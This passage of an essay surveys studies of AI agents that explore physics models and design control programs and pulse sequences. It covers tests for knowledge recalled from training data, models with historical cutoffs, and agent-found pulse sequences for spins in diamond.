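Researchers can also test an agent on real physics without naming the system. In *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) built SciExplorer, an agent based on GPT-5 that can run simulated experiments, write code and draw graphs. For a damped double pendulum, they asked it, "Can you find a model that reproduces the observe_experiment function?" They told it that the system has two coordinates and explained how to set their starting values and the measurement times, but didn't say that the system was a pendulum or that a differential equation governed its motion.

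The mechanical systems had up to three coordinates or up to ten particles moving in a plane, and some included particles that the agent could not see. Nägele and Marquardt ran the agent five times on each system, and it found the correct model at least once in all but three. For waves on a ring of 100 points, they ran it six times on each case, and it succeeded at least once in all but one. For quantum spins, the agent had to identify the forces within a broad class that they had specified. A version without tools, which received graphs of the same number of randomly chosen experiments, did not find the correct model in the case they compared.

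For one of the wave systems, the agent took an equation from the literature and made the new measurements it needed to complete the model. It looked at graphs of several experiments and identified a nonlinear Schrödinger equation, a standard equation for light and matter waves. It then measured an unknown background force, found that the force had the shape of a cosine, and checked the complete model against new data.

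Nägele and Marquardt draw the same conclusion from the agent's failures. It had particular trouble with systems unlike any known model, such as a particle moving over an arbitrary landscape of hills and valleys, which indicates that it relied on its broad knowledge for the others. Withholding a system's name makes the agent recognise it from its behaviour instead. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, similarly restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. Such a puzzle can still be recognisable from its structure, as relativity was from its algebra.

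A more informative design varies how much prior knowledge the agent is given. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piȩkos and colleagues, 2025) does this with physics problems. If an agent succeeds only when the variables have familiar names, its success depends on recognition. But testers can control only what is in the instructions, not what the model learned in training.

### Models that stop at a date

A cleaner test would use a model trained only on text from before the discovery. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends such tests and cites a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to use a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1911. The model would receive the observations available before general relativity, along with consistency requirements, and would have to arrive at principles like Einstein's.

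Michael Hla tried something similar in a project called *Machina Mirabilis*. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1900 and tested whether it could work out quantum mechanics. Failure could mean that a language model can't go beyond its training text, or just that this one was too small or trained on too little text.

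If a historical model did rediscover a technique, later text might have slipped into its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several historical models for such leaks, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It first measured how well each model predicted text about the events, which should get worse for events after the model's cut-off date. This generally happened, but the measure can't rule out leaks, so the study also asked the models about each event. A correct answer about an event after the cut-off reveals a leak, but a correct answer about an earlier event doesn't show that the model is free of leaks, because it may have learned the answer from a modern account.

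The same difficulty would affect tests of the techniques that agents have rediscovered. For the Carnot cycle, the training text would have to stop before 1824, which leaves far less to train on. For quantum teleportation, it would have to stop before 1993. Removing only the papers on teleportation would not be enough, since later books on quantum computing assume knowledge of it. An agent that begins with random weights avoids the problem because it has read nothing, so only its task has to be checked for hints, which is easier than checking billions of words of text.

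### Programs that control a flow

Many researchers want a better technique and don't mind if the agent builds on old ones. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) had language-model agents write short programs to control simulated fluids. The programs could combine delays, filters, simple rules and similar elements, but could not contain neural networks. An agent wrote a program, ran it in the simulator, looked at the score and revised it. The agent could use only the public interface and could not see hidden variables or change the simulator.

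Garnier and colleagues compared the programs with the best policies from deep reinforcement learning on 13 problems, giving both the same observations, actions, rewards and number of simulations. The programs matched or beat the learned policies on 10 of the 13. A specialist can also read the programs, work out what each rule does and look for it in the literature, which is much harder to do with network weights.

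Garnier and colleagues write that the comparison isolates the effect of how the controller is represented, but the two methods also start with different knowledge, even when they run the same number of simulations. A PPO network begins with random weights and has to discover from the score that, for example, opposing a disturbance weakens it. A coding agent's training data probably included that idea many times, and papers on flow control, including the one on jets that calm the wake of a cylinder, had been public for years. The result is good evidence that a short rule can do the job of a neural network, but it doesn't show how much of the rule the agent worked out from the simulator.

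### Improving on a named pulse sequence

Reed and colleagues gave an agent the explicit target of beating yxx48, the pulse sequence that Peng and colleagues' evolved networks had found with human help. They supplied 89 journal articles and the same three-spin simulation, and allowed sequences of up to 96 steps. They restricted the search to conventional methods, such as testing every member of a small family of sequences, and fixed the scoring program before the search so that the agent could not alter it. They used Peng and colleagues' logarithmic score, adjusted to compare short and long sequences fairly. Each extra point means an error about 2.7 times smaller.

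The agent ran 49 computer experiments in about 16 hours and scored some 10 million sequences. The main steps were:

| Sequence | What came before it | Score | Error compared with yxx48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yxx48 | the published target | 12.9 | 1 |
| Z2 | three hours of search | 15.77 | 18 times smaller |
| W1 | an instruction to consult the literature | 17.96 | 160 times smaller |
| W_rev | an hour's work by a separate reasoning model | 19.49 | 753 times smaller |

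(The score for yxx48 and the error ratios for Z2 and W1 follow from the reported scores and the ratio of 753.) The search had stalled at Z2 until a person told the agent to look at the literature again, and the next step produced the largest single gain. The agent had had access to the 89 articles from the beginning, so access to the relevant knowledge was not enough. Human help also contributed to W_rev, since Reed and colleagues decided to have the agent write up the unsolved problem and pass it to another model.

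The most useful sequence was B1, a variation on W1 that scored lower than W_rev. When Reed and colleagues gave each spin its own random frequency shift, as in a real material, W_rev became less accurate than yxx48 at a modest level of disorder. B1 remained more accurate, with errors 15 to 27 times smaller than those of yxx48 over the range tested. It had also beaten yxx48 in all 23 other conditions they tried, which varied the pulses and the strength of the forces between spins. All of these results come from simulations, and an experiment is still in preparation, whereas Peng and colleagues had tested yxx48 on real crystals.

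Reed and colleagues' software records every experiment and notes whether each claim came from the literature, a measurement or a calculation. The record shows which ideas the agent looked up and what it tried before and after, though not what the model remembered from training. The result is therefore easier to trace than most results from language models, but it isn't rediscovery.

### A new sequence for spins in diamond

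The agents in *AI Scientist Discovered Robust Quantum Control* controlled defects in diamond whose spins have three levels instead of two. One group of agents designed pulse sequences and tested them in simulation, and another agent ran the best ones in the laboratory, recalibrating the equipment when it drifted. The agents' sequence, AID-ROD-1, preserved the spins' state for 18.6 microseconds, compared with 9.8 microseconds for DROID-C3PO, the human-designed sequence to beat.

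People set the goal and supplied a collection of papers on decoupling. The overall plan, which came from the same published work as DROID-C3PO, was to find a short block of pulses that cancels the strongest disturbances, then arrange several altered copies of the block to cancel the weaker ones. The agents had to choose the pulses for an 18-pulse block and combine seven such blocks. Each pulse has two tones with eight possible phases each, so the phases alone allow 64¹⁸ blocks, or 108 bits. The block they settled on repeats a six-pulse unit three times, and the phases allow only 64⁶ such units, or 36 bits.

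The researchers worked out afterwards why the block succeeds. Variations in the magnetic field shift the upper two levels in opposite directions, and strain in the crystal shifts them in the same direction. In the equations, these disturbances are proportional to S_z and S_z², where S_z is the spin along the field. Each repetition of the six-pulse unit turns the axes, so that z becomes x, x becomes y and y becomes z. Over three repetitions, the effects of the magnetic variations add up to

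(S_x − S_z) + (S_y − S_x) + (S_z − S_y) = 0

and those of the strain to a multiple of

S_x² + S_y² + S_z² = 2

which is the same for every state of the spin and so does no harm. DROID-C3PO doesn't fully cancel the effect of strain during the pulses until much later in its cycle. When the researchers used only two of the three levels, where strain has no separate effect, the agents' sequence did about as well as the corresponding human design. This supports their explanation of the advantage.

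WAHUHA is based on the old idea of sharing the time equally among three axes. The agents added an arrangement of pulses that applies this idea to both kinds of disturbance within a short block. They can't have copied the whole sequence from DROID-C3PO, since theirs works differently and lasts almost twice as long in the same diamond. But the six-pulse unit could still come partly from the papers they were given or the text their models were trained on.
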